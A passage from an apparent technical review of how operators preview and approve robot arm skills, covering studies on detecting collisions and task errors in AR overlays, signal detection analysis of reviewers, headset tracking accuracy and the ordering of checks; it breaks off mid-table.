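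Fang and colleagues compared collecting corrections with RoboPocket to collecting them on a real robot. In both cases, they started with 100 demonstrations of block sorting, added 50 corrections and tested the resulting policy in 20 robot runs. The policy scored 0.91 out of 1 with the RoboPocket corrections and 0.88 with those from the real robot. Each correction took 55.7 seconds with RoboPocket and 91.5 seconds on the robot. The scores are too close to show that RoboPocket was better, but they suggest that corrections collected without a robot can be about as useful.

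The corrections were especially helpful for towel folding. The score fell from 0.73 to 0.50 when an expert watched videos of the robot's failures and then recorded demonstrations to fix them, but reached 0.88 with RoboPocket. In another test, four people sorted blocks in four rooms and recorded 12 corrections each. The score in the room where the policy had been weakest rose from 0.42 to 0.82. Using a phone is a practical way to find coverage errors because it is much easier to take to another room than a robot arm.

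However, a person following the path by hand may steer around a small error without noticing, so the error doesn't compound as it would on the robot. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the user may reach different situations from those the robot would reach. They also say that the drawn path cannot reliably reveal failures caused by force, friction or compliance (how parts give under load). For example, a person carrying the wet cup would grip it harder.

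Chance matters more here than in PHIL, because the robot will later make its own random draws instead of running the chunk shown on the phone. If a policy turns towards the box in one in ten draws from the same image, a single preview will look fine 90% of the time. Ten previews will all miss the problem about 35% of the time.

Ten volunteers with varying experience tried the system, and all said the drawn path helped them find the policy's failures. Seven called it very helpful. These are opinions, and the study did not test them by planting faults in a policy and counting how many the volunteers found.

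### Inspectable skills or neural policies?

If an operator can inspect a neural policy only in pieces, it is reasonable to question using one. Luebbers and colleagues argue for simpler skills that a person can review and edit. They call ARC-LfD a "safer-by-construction" alternative to neural policies, whose extra flexibility they consider "generally unneeded".

In ARC-LfD, a teacher who sees the gripper tip the cup can add a constraint that rules out tipped waypoints. The cup could still tip between waypoints, because ARC-LfD doesn't check the path there. In PHIL, the operator can only reject the tipping motion and demonstrate a level one, which makes tipping less likely but does not rule it out.

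The three ARC-LfD case studies are weak evidence for this position. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds field experience from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US contest for disaster-response robots. For jobs such as getting a robot out of a car, a team ran a fixed sequence of motions and previewed the next ones before executing them. According to the paper, this made the team more confident and reliable, but it reports no measured comparison, and people had programmed the motions rather than teaching them by demonstration.

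The best figures come from the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), in which the company StellarEdge AI describes its own system, tested only in simulation. A general-purpose AI model, GPT-6 Astra, plans a whole sequence, such as reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. The software draws the sequence on the camera image for the model, which can revise it before the robot moves. The robot then runs exactly the previewed sequence, and stops if a movement leaves the gripper more than 10 mm (the default limit) from its planned position.

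On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, Auriga's average success rate across five categories of task was 57.7%. The best entry that used a learned policy reached 56.4%, and even with 6,300 runs, that gap could be due to chance. When the benchmark randomised the scenes in one group of tasks, Auriga's success rate fell by 6.7 percentage points, while the rates of entries with learned policies fell by as much as 33.9 points.

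Auriga shows that motions fixed in advance can compete with a policy that reacts to every new image. But it supports Luebbers and colleagues less than it first appears to, because the reviewer was the AI model, not a person, and the simulated world stood still during the review. The preview was also one of many tools, alongside 3D measurements and checks after each movement. People can inspect each motion, but the neural network that chooses it is no easier to interpret than a robot policy, so a person could approve one motion without learning what the system will choose next time.

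One argument for neural policies is that they can do tasks where a fixed set of waypoints works poorly, such as folding a towel, which falls differently each time. With PHIL's corrections, X-VLA folded a towel in up to 72% of runs. On RoboDojo's precision tasks, the best entry with a learned policy succeeded in 76.0% of cases, about twice Auriga's 38.5%. But that entry paired its policy with an AI agent, and the best policy alone reached only 35.0% over the whole benchmark.

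The concern that neural policies might need a prohibitive number of demonstrations has become weaker since Luebbers and colleagues raised it in 2021. After ten demonstrations and five correction episodes, X-VLA put the lemon in the drawer in 92% of runs, although it had already learned from a great deal of other robot data.

Supporters of neural policies can also point to statistical testing, which counts a policy's failures without anyone having to read its weights. Thousands of runs in varied scenes can expose coverage errors that no preview of the current scene would show. But the results apply only to the conditions tested, as the losses in RoboDojo's randomised scenes show. Tests on real robots are also usually small. PHIL's best result, 25 successes in 25 runs, is still compatible with a failure rate of 11%.

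Luebbers and colleagues have the better argument when the task is carrying a cup or filling a crate. A few waypoints are enough for these tasks, and a neural policy would make the skill harder to check without making it much more useful. They offer no comparable alternative for folding a towel, so the operator has to rely mainly on the policy's test record.

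## How often do people catch the errors they are shown?

An operator may approve a motion even if the overlay draws a collision in the right place. Only a few experiments have measured how often people miss errors in a preview. They suggest that people usually notice a wrong or missing step, but often misjudge whether an arm will clear an obstacle.

### Judging collisions

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Half of the 14 motions ended in a collision, but the participants did not know the proportion. The blocks partly hid one another, so nobody could see all of them from one place.

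Each participant judged the same 14 motions in three set-ups. In one, a HoloLens headset drew a trail of arm poses over the real table, shaded from light to dark blue to show their order. In another, a monitor showed the same trail together with a depth camera's scan of the blocks, and participants turned the view with a mouse and keyboard. In the third, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they thought it would hit something.

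| What people saw | Accuracy | d′ | Mean time per motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay in a headset | 76% | 1.79 | 11.95 s |
| Model on a monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 19.39 s |
| Real arm, with a stop button | 60% | 0.82 | not comparable |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The headset did significantly better than both alternatives, but the monitor did not significantly beat the stop button on either accuracy or d′, a measure of sensitivity explained below. The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that checking a motion on a screen catches more collisions than watching the real arm with a finger on the button. People who had only the stop button misjudged four motions in ten, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

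The paper's own figures show that the headset cut the time taken by 38%, saving 7.44 seconds of the monitor's 19.39, although its headline claim is 62%. That number probably came from the monitor taking 62% longer than the headset. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) give the correct figure in the journal version, *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*. They also revise the stop button's d′ to 0.79, which changes none of the conclusions.

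The order of the set-ups is a more serious weakness. Everyone used the stop button first, then saw the same 14 motions again in the headset and on the monitor, so some of the headset's advantage over the stop button could come from practice. The comparison between headset and monitor is fairer, because half the participants used the headset first and the other half used the monitor first.

Even with the headset, the average participant got three or four of the 14 motions wrong. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, whereas chance alone would produce about 11 with so few motions. Some people were probably much better at this than others, so a workshop can't assume its operator will match the average.

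How the software draws the motion may also affect whether people catch errors. Rosen and colleagues first tried an animation, but people in early tests had to watch it several times to inspect the whole path. A trail of poses let them see the whole path at once. A line tracing only the gripper's path would have been simpler, but it would not have shown where the elbow went.

The headset and the monitor differed in several ways, so we cannot tell which difference helped. Many participants found the mouse controls cumbersome, and about a third said they liked walking around the robot. Kumar, Simangunsong and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, removed one of these differences by showing everything in the same headset. Their 21 participants directed a distant robot to collect scattered cubes and sort them into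 two bins. They worked faster when the headset drew the robot and cubes on a real table in front of them than when it showed an entirely virtual scene or camera pictures alone. This suggests that real surroundings help people judge space, and that the headset itself is not the whole explanation. But the participants already knew what had gone wrong, so the experiment measured how quickly they fixed an error, not whether they would have found it.

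The collision figures may also understate how well people would do with a current headset, because they come from a first-generation one with a small field of view. On the other hand, the drawn trail stayed still for as long as people wanted to look. An operator who needs 12 seconds to judge a motion would have far less time with PHIL, the system described earlier, which redraws a neural policy's next movements every half-second.

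### What d′ measures

Accuracy mixes a person's ability to recognise a faulty motion with their readiness to call a motion faulty. Someone who rejects everything will catch every collision without being able to recognise one. To separate the two, Rosen and colleagues used d′, also called sensitivity, which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the hit rate, the share of faulty motions that the person rejects. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound motions that the person rejects. The function z turns each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

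Signal detection theory assumes that each motion gives the observer some impression of danger. These impressions vary, but faulty motions seem more dangerous on average, by d′ standard deviations. The observer rejects any motion whose impression of danger exceeds a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both H, the share of faulty motions rejected, and F, the share of sound motions rejected, but leaves d′ unchanged. For example, a cautious reviewer who rejects 95% of faulty motions and 50% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.64. A reviewer who rejects 80% of faulty motions and 20% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.68. They are almost equally good at telling the two apart, although the first rejects far more.

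An unbiased observer puts the threshold halfway between the two averages and correctly judges a share Φ(d′/2) of both faulty and sound motions, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a d′ of 1.79, that share is 81%. Participants using the headset were less accurate, at 76%. Two likely reasons are that people who lean towards one answer make more mistakes at the same d′, and that an average d′ can hide some very weak individual scores.

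### Fifty faulty skills in a thousand

Half of the motions in the experiment were faulty, far more than anyone running a workshop would hope for. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 taught skills are faulty and that an unbiased reviewer checks them all. The table compares two such reviewers, one with the average sensitivity measured with the headset and one with the average measured with the monitor.

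| Result of the check | Headset (d′ = 1.79) | Monitor (d′ = 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty skills approved, out of 50 | 9 | 16 |
| Sound skills rejected, out of 950 | 176 | 303 |
| Share of rejected skills that are really faulty | 19% | 10% |
| Share of approved skills that are faulty | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The headset check cuts the share of faulty skills among those that go on to run from 5% to 1.2%, but four out of five rejected skills are sound. Because there are 19 sound skills for every faulty one, even a modest false-alarm rate means people reject more sound skills than faulty ones.

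Rosen and colleagues consider false alarms a problem because they slow down people and robots that work together. Before a first run, a false alarm may lead only to a second look or a new plan. It takes up more time if the operator edits the skill in response. An edit took two minutes on average in the ARC-LfD case studies, so 176 unnecessary edits would take nearly six hours at that rate. That may still be worthwhile if one of the missed faults would wreck a gripper.

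A more cautious reviewer misses fewer faults but rejects more sound skills. With a sensitivity (d′) of 1.79, catching 95% of the faulty skills means rejecting about 420 of the 950 sound ones. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires raising the sensitivity, for example with a clearer view or with software that measures the gap between the arm and the blocks.

The calculation treats every fault as being about as hard to see as the collisions in the experiment. Some faults are much easier.

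### Mistakes in the task itself

*Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2* (Gad, 2024), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, reports a small study in which people identified 97% of faulty runs. Through a headset, they watched a virtual arm act out a plan for stacking a real red cube on a real blue one. The virtual arm could not move the real cubes, so coloured slabs marked where each cube would end up. A text label showed each action before it began, and participants could replay them.

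Each of the four participants first saw a successful run to learn what the robot was supposed to do. They then judged ten more runs in mixed order. Three were sound and seven contained a planted fault. In some of the faulty runs, the robot released a cube too early, reached for a cube in the wrong place or never closed its gripper. In another, the plan had no step for grasping the blue cube.

The hardest fault to spot was a swap, in which the robot grasped the red cube although the label showed that it would grasp the blue one. The run ended with a neat stack in the wrong order. Participants had to replay the actions and compare them with the labels to find the fault. People can easily approve such a fault because the final scene looks almost right.

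The 97% figure is uncertain because four people judging seven faults make only 28 judgements, and a single miss would give 96%. Even if all 28 were independent, 27 correct answers would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 82%. Gad says that participants recognised the fault-free runs, but doesn't give a separate rate for them. That rate matters because seven of the ten runs were faulty, so a person who called every run a failure would have caught every fault. Gad credits replay with improving detection, but no one judged the runs without an overlay, and the evidence for the improvement is what participants said.

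Still, the size of the gap between this result and the 76% accuracy for collisions is not surprising. A cube on the wrong side of the table is easy to spot, while a near collision can depend on a few centimetres, often along the line of sight, where distance is hardest to judge. Rosen and colleagues noticed their overlay drifting by several centimetres during long use, enough to make a hit look like a miss. *ARMADA* (2024) describes a related problem in a system that shows people a virtual robot while they record demonstrations by hand. Some recordings failed on replay because the robot's position was slightly off, which the paper attributes partly to poor depth perception in the display.

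The stacking participants also had more help: they had seen a correct run and had labels showing what each action should be, so they could look for a mismatch. The people judging collisions had to work out from the geometry alone whether the arm would fit, and were told to answer quickly as well as accurately. The higher score is therefore mainly evidence about how well people catch intent errors when they have a clear reference to compare against. It is weak evidence of how well the same display would reveal a collision, such as the robot's elbow brushing a shelf.

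Diehl and colleagues had earlier run a larger study of the same general idea, with 18 participants and three designs that combined different interfaces and displays. They wanted to find out how well people detect errors with each design, and what augmented reality adds to a conventional simulation such as RViz. They list more realistic feedback among the advantages of the augmented-reality designs. Realism may well help people catch errors, but it doesn't measure how many they caught.

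### From noticing an error to acting on it

A preview also fails if the operator notices a fault and approves the skill anyway. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (2024) offers some evidence that this happens. Thirty-one people taught a Pepper robot where six workshop objects belonged by arranging them on a shelf. The robot then used speech, a picture on its tablet or both to report what it had learned, and the person had to say whether it was right. The errors were the robot vision system's own mistakes rather than planted ones, and the most common was overlooking an object.

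Each person did this three times, making 93 interactions. The paper reports that in 90.3% of them, people correctly judged whether the robot had made an error. That figure includes many interactions in which the robot had made no error. By the paper's counts, the vision system made at least one error in 39 interactions, and people correctly identified the errors in 31 of those (79%).

In 7 of those 31 interactions, the person had told the robot that everything was correct and reported the error only on a questionnaire afterwards. A robot that acted on those spoken answers would have kept the wrong arrangement. People identified the errors without first approving the result in only 24 of the 39 interactions (62%). They might take more care when approving the movement of an arm, because the consequences would be more serious. But an approval button records only the operator's answer, which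 this experiment shows can differ from what the operator believes.

Finding one error can also lead people to stop looking too early. In three interactions, people reported one problem and overlooked another. Five of the nine inaccurate judgements occurred when the robot only spoke, two when it only showed a picture, and two when it did both. These numbers are too small to rank the methods, but speech may be harder to check because a listener has to remember which of the six objects the robot has mentioned, while a picture stays in view. An animated preview may have the same problem, since an early movement is no longer visible when the operator thinks of a question about it.

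People act on a preview when it tells them something immediately useful. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Macciò, Carfì and Mastrogiovanni, 2022), 12 people assembled a wooden chair with a robot that passed them parts and tools. Each person did the job once without a headset and once with a headset that showed a virtual arm moving three seconds ahead of the real one. With the preview, people had significantly fewer accidental collisions with the robot and stepped in more often to help it, for example by straightening a badly placed tool so that the robot could grasp it.

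Those small corrections are encouraging because they show people using a preview to prevent a failure as well as to get out of the way. The preview did not save time, though. Macciò and colleagues suggest that this was because the robot followed a fixed script and each collision delayed a job of about ten minutes by only a few seconds. Participants could also keep watching and react as they worked. They did not have to decide once, before the arm moved, whether a whole motion was safe, which is a less forgiving task.

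### Predicting what the robot will do in another scene

An operator who approves a pouring skill after one preview is usually also predicting that the robot will pour correctly tomorrow, when the bowl has moved. To find a coverage error through previews, the operator has to infer from a few examples how the skill behaves in a scene they don't show.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested how well 39 people could predict the routes of two simple simulated robots that moved around a grid. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package by a route that balanced length against the penalty for driving through mud. The other could pick up a skateboard, which lowered the penalty for each later step, so a detour to fetch it was sometimes worthwhile. Participants watched examples of each robot's best routes, practised predicting new ones and received corrections.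 They then drew the route they expected the robot to take on grids they had not seen.

Participants were much better at predicting the taxi than the skateboarder, which Narayan attributes to the skateboarder's choices being more finely balanced. Even with the taxi, a person could learn that the robot tries to avoid mud and still predict the wrong route. If the penalty for crossing a patch of mud is greater than the penalty for two extra moves, the robot will take a two-move detour, but someone who doesn't know the size of the penalty may expect it to drive straight through. A single preview of the robot avoiding mud would not show exactly how many extra moves it would make to do so.

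The experiment mainly tested whether wrong examples would help. During practice, one group had to explain and correct an incorrect route, another had to explain its own predictions, and a third only made predictions. The type of practice had no significant effect on performance, either immediately or among the 30 people who returned a day or so later. The thesis suggests that explaining and correcting routes helps people remember a robot's behaviour. The averages are consistent with this, but only 8 to 12 people per group returned, so the differences may be due to chance.

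Accuracy varied more clearly with how people reasoned. Those who mostly explained the robot's choices in terms of costs and trade-offs generally predicted better than those who tried to copy earlier examples. It might be useful to teach this approach in a training course, although people who reason this way may simply be better at the task to begin with. The approach also depends on the robot having stable trade-offs. The grid robots did, because they always chose the best route according to fixed costs, but a neural policy that imitates demonstrations may respond to irrelevant details such as the colour of the tablecloth.

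People can also notice an error but misunderstand its cause. In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, one participant accidentally left a soldering tin beside the shelf, and the robot reported it as being on the shelf. The participant concluded that the robot always looked for the same set of objects and assumed they were there. In fact, the shelf area defined in the software was slightly too wide. An operator who makes this kind of mistake may overlook the real fault while guarding against one that does not exist.

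About a third of the participants in that experiment deliberately tested the robot, for example by turning a tube of glue on its side or hiding one object behind another. These were informal versions of the tests that a good check for coverage errors requires. For a taught skill, the operator can move the bowl to several awkward places and preview the motion again each time, so that they have less to predict.

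### When every skill has looked fine so far

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. It is a particular risk when a person must approve many skills in a row and nearly all are sound. After 40 good previews, the operator has good reason to expect the next one to be good too, and that expectation can affect how much evidence they need before rejecting it.

Signal detection theory shows how damaging this can be even if the operator's eyesight and attention are as good as ever. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 skills are faulty and the reviewer has a d′ of 1.79. A reviewer who sets the threshold to minimise total mistakes will reject very few skills, wrongly rejecting only about 5 sound ones but approving about 39 of the 50 faulty ones. This reviewer makes 44 mistakes, compared with 185 for the unbiased reviewer. Accuracy therefore rises from 81% to nearly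 96%, though approving every skill without looking would give 95%.

A manager who judged reviewers by how often they were right would therefore reward the one who let most of the faults through. Even without a manager, reviewers are under the same pressure to approve if each rejection means extra work and most rejections turn out to be unnecessary. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in visual search, where people miss more targets when targets are rare, largely because they become more willing to conclude that nothing is there.

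Fatigue may also lower sensitivity (d′) itself. A tired operator might judge the gap behind a stack of blocks from the chair instead of walking around the table to check it. If this reduced d′ from 1.79 to 0.94, an unbiased reviewer would miss 16 faulty skills instead of 9 and reject 127 more sound ones.

The experiments on previews offer little evidence about either effect, because they were short and showed participants many faults. The average participant in the collision study spent 12 seconds on each motion and less than three minutes in total judging motions in the headset. Half of those motions were faulty, as were 70% of the runs in the stacking study. People who expect frequent faults have a reason to keep looking for them. Detection rates could easily be lower for an operator at the end of a shift who has not seen a faulty skill for a month.

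Mixing previews with known faults into the ordinary ones can show how many errors an operator misses, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into luggage scans. The planted faults also give the operator something to find. Measuring one person's miss rate precisely takes many planted faults, because an operator who misses 4 out of 20 could have a true miss rate from about 6% to 44%. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, because someone who spots every swapped cube may still approve a motion in which the arm clips the shelf.

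## What can a correct-looking overlay hide?

People can miss errors that a preview shows. An overlay can also omit a fault altogether, or draw the arm a few centimetres from where it will go, so even a perfectly attentive operator may approve a bad skill.

### One motion out of many

An overlay of a keyframe skill shows only one of the many motions the skill can produce. If 5% of those motions would hit a shelf, a single preview will usually look fine. The operator would need 59 faultless previews to rule out a fault this common with 95% confidence, by the clean-run calculation given earlier.

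Small risks at each keyframe also add up. If a skill has eight keyframes and each has a 1% chance of producing a waypoint that is too low, about 8% of runs will contain at least one.

The robot may also run a different motion from the one the operator saw. Luebbers and colleagues say that the grippers ARC-LfD draws are the waypoints the robot will execute. But they also say that the robot samples waypoints from the keyframes one after another during execution, which could produce a new set. The new set would still meet the stated constraints, but could differ in any way the operator had not thought to constrain.

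The simplest remedy is to save the approved motion and send exactly that to the robot. The software has to save the whole planned path as well as the waypoints, because many motion planners search at random and can join the same waypoints in different ways. However, the robot then repeats one fixed motion, so the operator has to approve a new one whenever the bowl moves.

Another option is to show the spread of motions, for example as a translucent tube that contains most of them. Containing most whole runs takes a wider tube than containing most of the positions at each keyframe. Suppose the gripper's height varies independently at each of eight keyframes, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A band of 5.9 cm either side of the average contains 95% of the heights at any one keyframe, but only 66% of runs stay inside it at all eight keyframes. To contain 95%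 of whole runs, the band has to extend 8.2 cm either side. A tube that wide may touch a shelf that very few runs would hit, so the operator would reject more skills that are sound.

With a neural policy, both remedies are limited to the second or two of motion that a preview can show.

### Missing parts of the robot

ARC-LfD draws only the gripper, so the operator cannot see where the elbow will go. Luebbers and colleagues used a Sawyer arm, which has seven joints, one more than it needs to put the gripper in a given position and orientation. The elbow can therefore swing while the gripper stays still. If the upper arm and forearm are each 40 cm long and the wrist is 60 cm from the shoulder, the elbow can be anywhere within its joint limits on a circle with a radius of √(40² − 30²) ≈ 26 cm. Two motions that look identical in the overlay could put the elbow half a metre apart, and one might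 hit a shelf that the other misses.

ARC-LfD also leaves out the path between waypoints. In *Combining Interactive Spatial Augmented Reality with Head-Mounted Display*, Bambušek, Materna and colleagues describe an even sparser preview for pick-and-place programs. It shows a virtual gripper where the robot will look for an object and a virtual object where the robot will put it down. The robot plans the path between the two from the current state of the workspace. The display is well suited to one of their experimental tasks, in which people had to find and correct mistakes such as wrong object types and overlapping positions, but it would not show the arm hitting a lamp along the way.

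A similar problem arises if the overlay shows the gripper but not the object it is holding. An operator might raise the path until the drawn gripper passes 8 cm above a stack of blocks. If the held object hangs 10 cm below the gripper, it will still hit the stack.

Rosen and colleagues drew the whole arm at successive poses, which shows the elbow but can hide the scene behind the arm. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *EVE*, had the same problem with a phone app in which people guide a life-size virtual arm to record demonstrations. They let the user hide the arm and see only a cylinder at the gripper, green when the gripper is open and red when it is closed. This makes it easier to judge where the gripper will go but impossible to check the elbow, so an operator would have to watch the motion once with the arm shown and once with it hidden.

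### Errors in alignment

If the software has the orientation of the robot's base wrong by an angle θ, it draws a point at distance r from the base out of place by about r tan θ. An error of 1 degree shifts the drawing of a tool 0.8 m from the base by about 14 mm, even if the software has the base's position exactly right.

The software works out the marker's tilt from the apparent positions of its corners, so small position errors can easily matter when the marker is small. If the marker is 6 cm wide and the software places one edge 1 mm too high, the tilt will be wrong by about 1 degree. A larger marker, or several markers spread around the workspace, would reduce this error.

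Other systems have the user do the alignment. In *MR-GLi* (2026), which is about remotely controlling an underwater arm, the user slides a virtual arm along three axes and rotates it about the vertical axis until it covers the real one. The software saves the alignment for later sessions. The user cannot tilt the virtual arm, so the method can't correct for a base that leans slightly. *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery*, a systematic review of overlays for surgeons, found that manual registration had the highest average error of the methods it compared.

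An overlay can look well aligned when it isn't. *Deep hashing for global registration of preoperative CT and video images* describes a method for fitting a 3D model of a liver to images from a surgical camera. In tests on an artificial liver, the overlay seemed to match the images even though errors exceeded 10 mm. The average error over 21 images was 21.9 mm, and the largest part of it was along the camera's line of sight, where a shift barely changes how the overlay looks. A headset helps with depth by showing each eye a different picture, but an operator should still check the alignment from a second position, roughly at right angles to the first.

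### How accurate are current headsets?

After registration, the headset has to keep track of its own position. If its estimate is off by 4 cm, it draws the robot 4 cm out of place. *XR Reality Check* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for four headsets and one pair of glasses in a room with motion-capture cameras. One person wore a headset and a helmet carrying two more devices, so that all three went through the same movements.

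The table gives their averages. The relative error is the error that arises over 10 cm of movement. The absolute error is the distance between the estimated and true positions over a whole recording, after a single alignment.

| Device | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | 0.52 cm | 3.62 cm |
| Meta Quest 3 | 0.77 cm | 4.52 cm |
| Magic Leap 2 | 0.93 cm | 6.11 cm |
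| XReal Air 2 Ultra | 1.29 cm | 8.44 cm |
| HoloLens 2 | 1.43 cm | 9.11 cm |

With absolute errors like these, no device in the test could show whether an object will fit into a crate with 10 mm to spare. But the test was harder than most previews would be. The wearer moved at speeds from a slow walk to a jog, and half the conditions used bare walls, which give a headset's cameras little to track. When Hu and colleagues removed the patterns from the walls, the absolute error of the XReal glasses rose from 9.1 to 18.2 cm in one fast exercise, while the Vision Pro's barely changed. Stepping from side to side more quickly raised the HoloLens 2's error from 9.8 to 16.1 cm.

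Headsets locate objects much more accurately when nothing moves. In *Inside-out Infrared Marker Tracking via Head Mounted Displays for Smart Robot Programming* (2023), a HoloLens located a pointing device an arm's length away with average errors of 1.9 mm and 0.37 degrees when both were still, and 22.1 mm and 3.87 degrees when both moved. An operator needs to walk around the table to see behind things, so it is probably best to stop at each new position before judging a gap.

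Surgical researchers have produced some of the most careful measurements. *Semi-Automatic Infrared Calibration for Augmented Reality Systems in Surgery* (2024) reports average errors of 2.0 mm and 1.1 degrees in a static test of a HoloLens 2 registered to a surgical robot's tracking system. *A Mixed Reality System for Robust Manikin Localization in Childbirth Training* (2026) reports a discrepancy of 3.6 mm between a Quest headset and a depth camera wired to it. *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery*, a review, reports average errors of 2.58 mm over 27 studies and 1.26 degrees over eight, but rates the certainty of most of this evidence as very low.

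For a robot arm, the errors in angle matter more than the small errors in position. An error of 1.1 degrees at the base would displace a gripper 0.8 m away by about 15 mm, far more than the 2 mm position error. The 2 cm average error that Dogangun and colleagues measured with their real robot is therefore not surprising. Many robot overlays have no similar published figures. *Referencing between a Head-Mounted Device and Robotic Manipulators* (2019) notes that the vast majority of earlier work never addressed alignment precision, and mostly reported measures such as user feedback and completion time.

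Whether an error of 1 or 2 cm matters depends on the task. *EasyREG* (2025) reports that surgeons need errors below 3 mm for low- and medium-risk operations and below 1 mm for high-risk ones. A robot that inserts a peg with 50 micrometres of clearance needs far better accuracy than any of these headsets offers, while an arm that passes 10 cm above a box can tolerate an error of 2 cm. Between these extremes, the risk of a collision rises quickly as the gap narrows. Suppose the alignment error in the direction of a shelf follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 14 mm. If the overlay shows the arm clearing the shelf by 10 mm, the arm will hit it about 24% of the time. The chance falls to about 2% at 30 mm and to less than one in 5,000 at 50 mm.

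When a gap is narrow, the operator needs to measure it with something other than the headset. Bambušek and colleagues, who put the first HoloLens's precision at 3 to 5 mm, used cameras on the robot's forearms, rather than the headset, to find the exact position of the object to be picked up. The user first showed the robot roughly where to look.

Alignment can also worsen during use. *End-to-End assessment of AR-assisted neurosurgery systems* (2023) describes how drawings in a HoloLens 2 drift from where the user registered them. The system's software puts them back whenever the headset detects a QR code fixed relative to the target. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) presents a system that corrects alignment continuously. It uses a shared marker to roughly align a Magic Leap 2 headset with a robot dog, then keeps fitting the headset's map of the room to the robot's laser scans.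 A robot arm without a laser scanner would need the QR code or an extra sensor.

### Depth and field of view

A near object normally hides whatever is behind it, which helps people judge distance. A headset draws the virtual arm on top of everything unless the software has the shapes of the real objects. If the arm will pass behind a post, the headset may draw it in front, and the operator may not be able to tell whether the arm will pass in front of the post, behind it or through it.

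Yang, Xie and colleagues measured errors of this kind with ten people wearing a HoloLens 2 (*Impact of Target and Tool Visualization on Depth Perception and Usability*, 2025). When participants tried to touch the centre of a virtual ball, they typically reached 21 mm too far if it looked solid and 32 mm too far if it was see-through. The headset's hand tracking measured where their fingers were, so part of the error may have come from the tracking rather than from their judgement.

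Participants then pointed a real probe at a dot on a virtual skull. With a solid-looking skull, the median error was 12 mm when the skull always covered the probe. It fell to 5 mm when the probe could hide the parts of the skull behind it, which required the software to track the probe.

Software can do the same for other objects if it has their shapes. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) describes placing an invisible model of a robot's head over the real one, so that the headset leaves out any graphics behind it. Every box on a cluttered table would need such a model. A scan of the room could supply rough shapes, but a box put down after the scan would be missing until the next one.

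The display may also be too narrow to show the whole motion. The first HoloLens could draw across only about 30 degrees of the wearer's view, a strip roughly 54 cm wide at a distance of 1 m. An operator watching the gripper from there could easily miss the elbow. Standing twice as far away doubles the width of the strip but makes small gaps harder to judge. Bambušek and colleagues supplemented the narrow display with a projector above the table. The projector also let people without headsets see part of what the user was doing, but it can't draw a path in mid-air. Newer headsets have wider displays, but replaying a motion to watch different parts of the arm is still worthwhile.

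### Grip, spills and speed

A virtual gripper cannot move a real object, so an overlay does not test whether the grip will hold. Adding virtual objects can make the overlay look more convincing, but it still does not test the grip. Gad originally planned to use virtual cubes, but the virtual arm ended up only miming the stacking of real ones. Without virtual cubes, it was hard to tell in simulation whether the robot had grasped anything.

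Gad tried two ways of picking up a virtual cube. In one, a physics engine pressed the gripper's fingers against the cube until friction held it. In the other, the program attached the cube to the gripper, and the fingers visibly sank into it. An attached cube cannot slip, however heavy or wet the real one is. The friction version could show a slip, but only if someone supplied the right weight and friction values, which again means building the kind of model a physics simulator needs. Gad used real cubes in the study partly to avoid modelling the surroundings.

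An overlay can also fail to show a spill when the cup stays upright. While a gripper accelerates steadily sideways at a rate a, the surface of the liquid tilts to a slope of a/g, where g is 9.8 m/s². At 2 m/s², the liquid in a cup 8 cm wide rises about 8 mm up one side. If the cup is full to within 5 mm of the rim, it will spill.

The operator is unlikely to foresee this from the drawing. A trail of still poses doesn't show speed, and an animation shows the right speed only if the software plays it in real time. A constraint on the cup's angle would not help, because the angle is correct throughout. A limit on acceleration would help, but somebody has to realise that the task needs one.

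### Changes after approval

An operator's approval applies to the workspace as it was during the preview. If people move something on a shared table once every 30 minutes on average, at random times, the chance of at least one change within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/30). That is about 6% if the robot starts two minutes after the preview, and 86% if it starts an hour later. Most of these changes will be harmless, but the operator gave approval without seeing them.

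The wait could be much longer in the workshops Bambušek and colleagues consider, which have more workspaces than robots. A worker there can program a task at one table while the robot is working at another. By the time the robot arrives, someone may have moved the objects. The robot's base also has to be where the software expects it.

ARC-LfD works without a model of the whole environment, so it has no record of the approved scene to compare with the current one. If a colleague puts a box in the robot's path after the preview, the software cannot detect it. A depth camera could record the workspace at approval and again just before the run, and software could cancel the approval if anything near the path had changed. The camera would need a clear view of the whole path, and it could still miss a thin cable or a drinking glass.

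A robot that repeats the approved motion exactly may hit the new box, while one that plans its path from the current scene may avoid it, but only by following a path that nobody has approved. Software could run the approved motion only if the scene is unchanged, and otherwise plan a new path and show it to the operator. That would still not protect someone who reaches across the table after the arm has started to move.

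## Which check should come when, and who answers for the result?

No single check covers all four kinds of error, so a workshop has to combine several. It makes sense to start with cheap checks that do no harm if the skill fails, and to move the real arm only after fixing the faults they find. The table gives one workable order.

| Check | Errors it targets | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback while demonstrating | Awkward arm postures that spoil the demonstrations | Every demonstration |
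| Automatic tests of constraints and collisions | Workspace errors, and intent errors that break a written condition | Every change to the skill or the scene |
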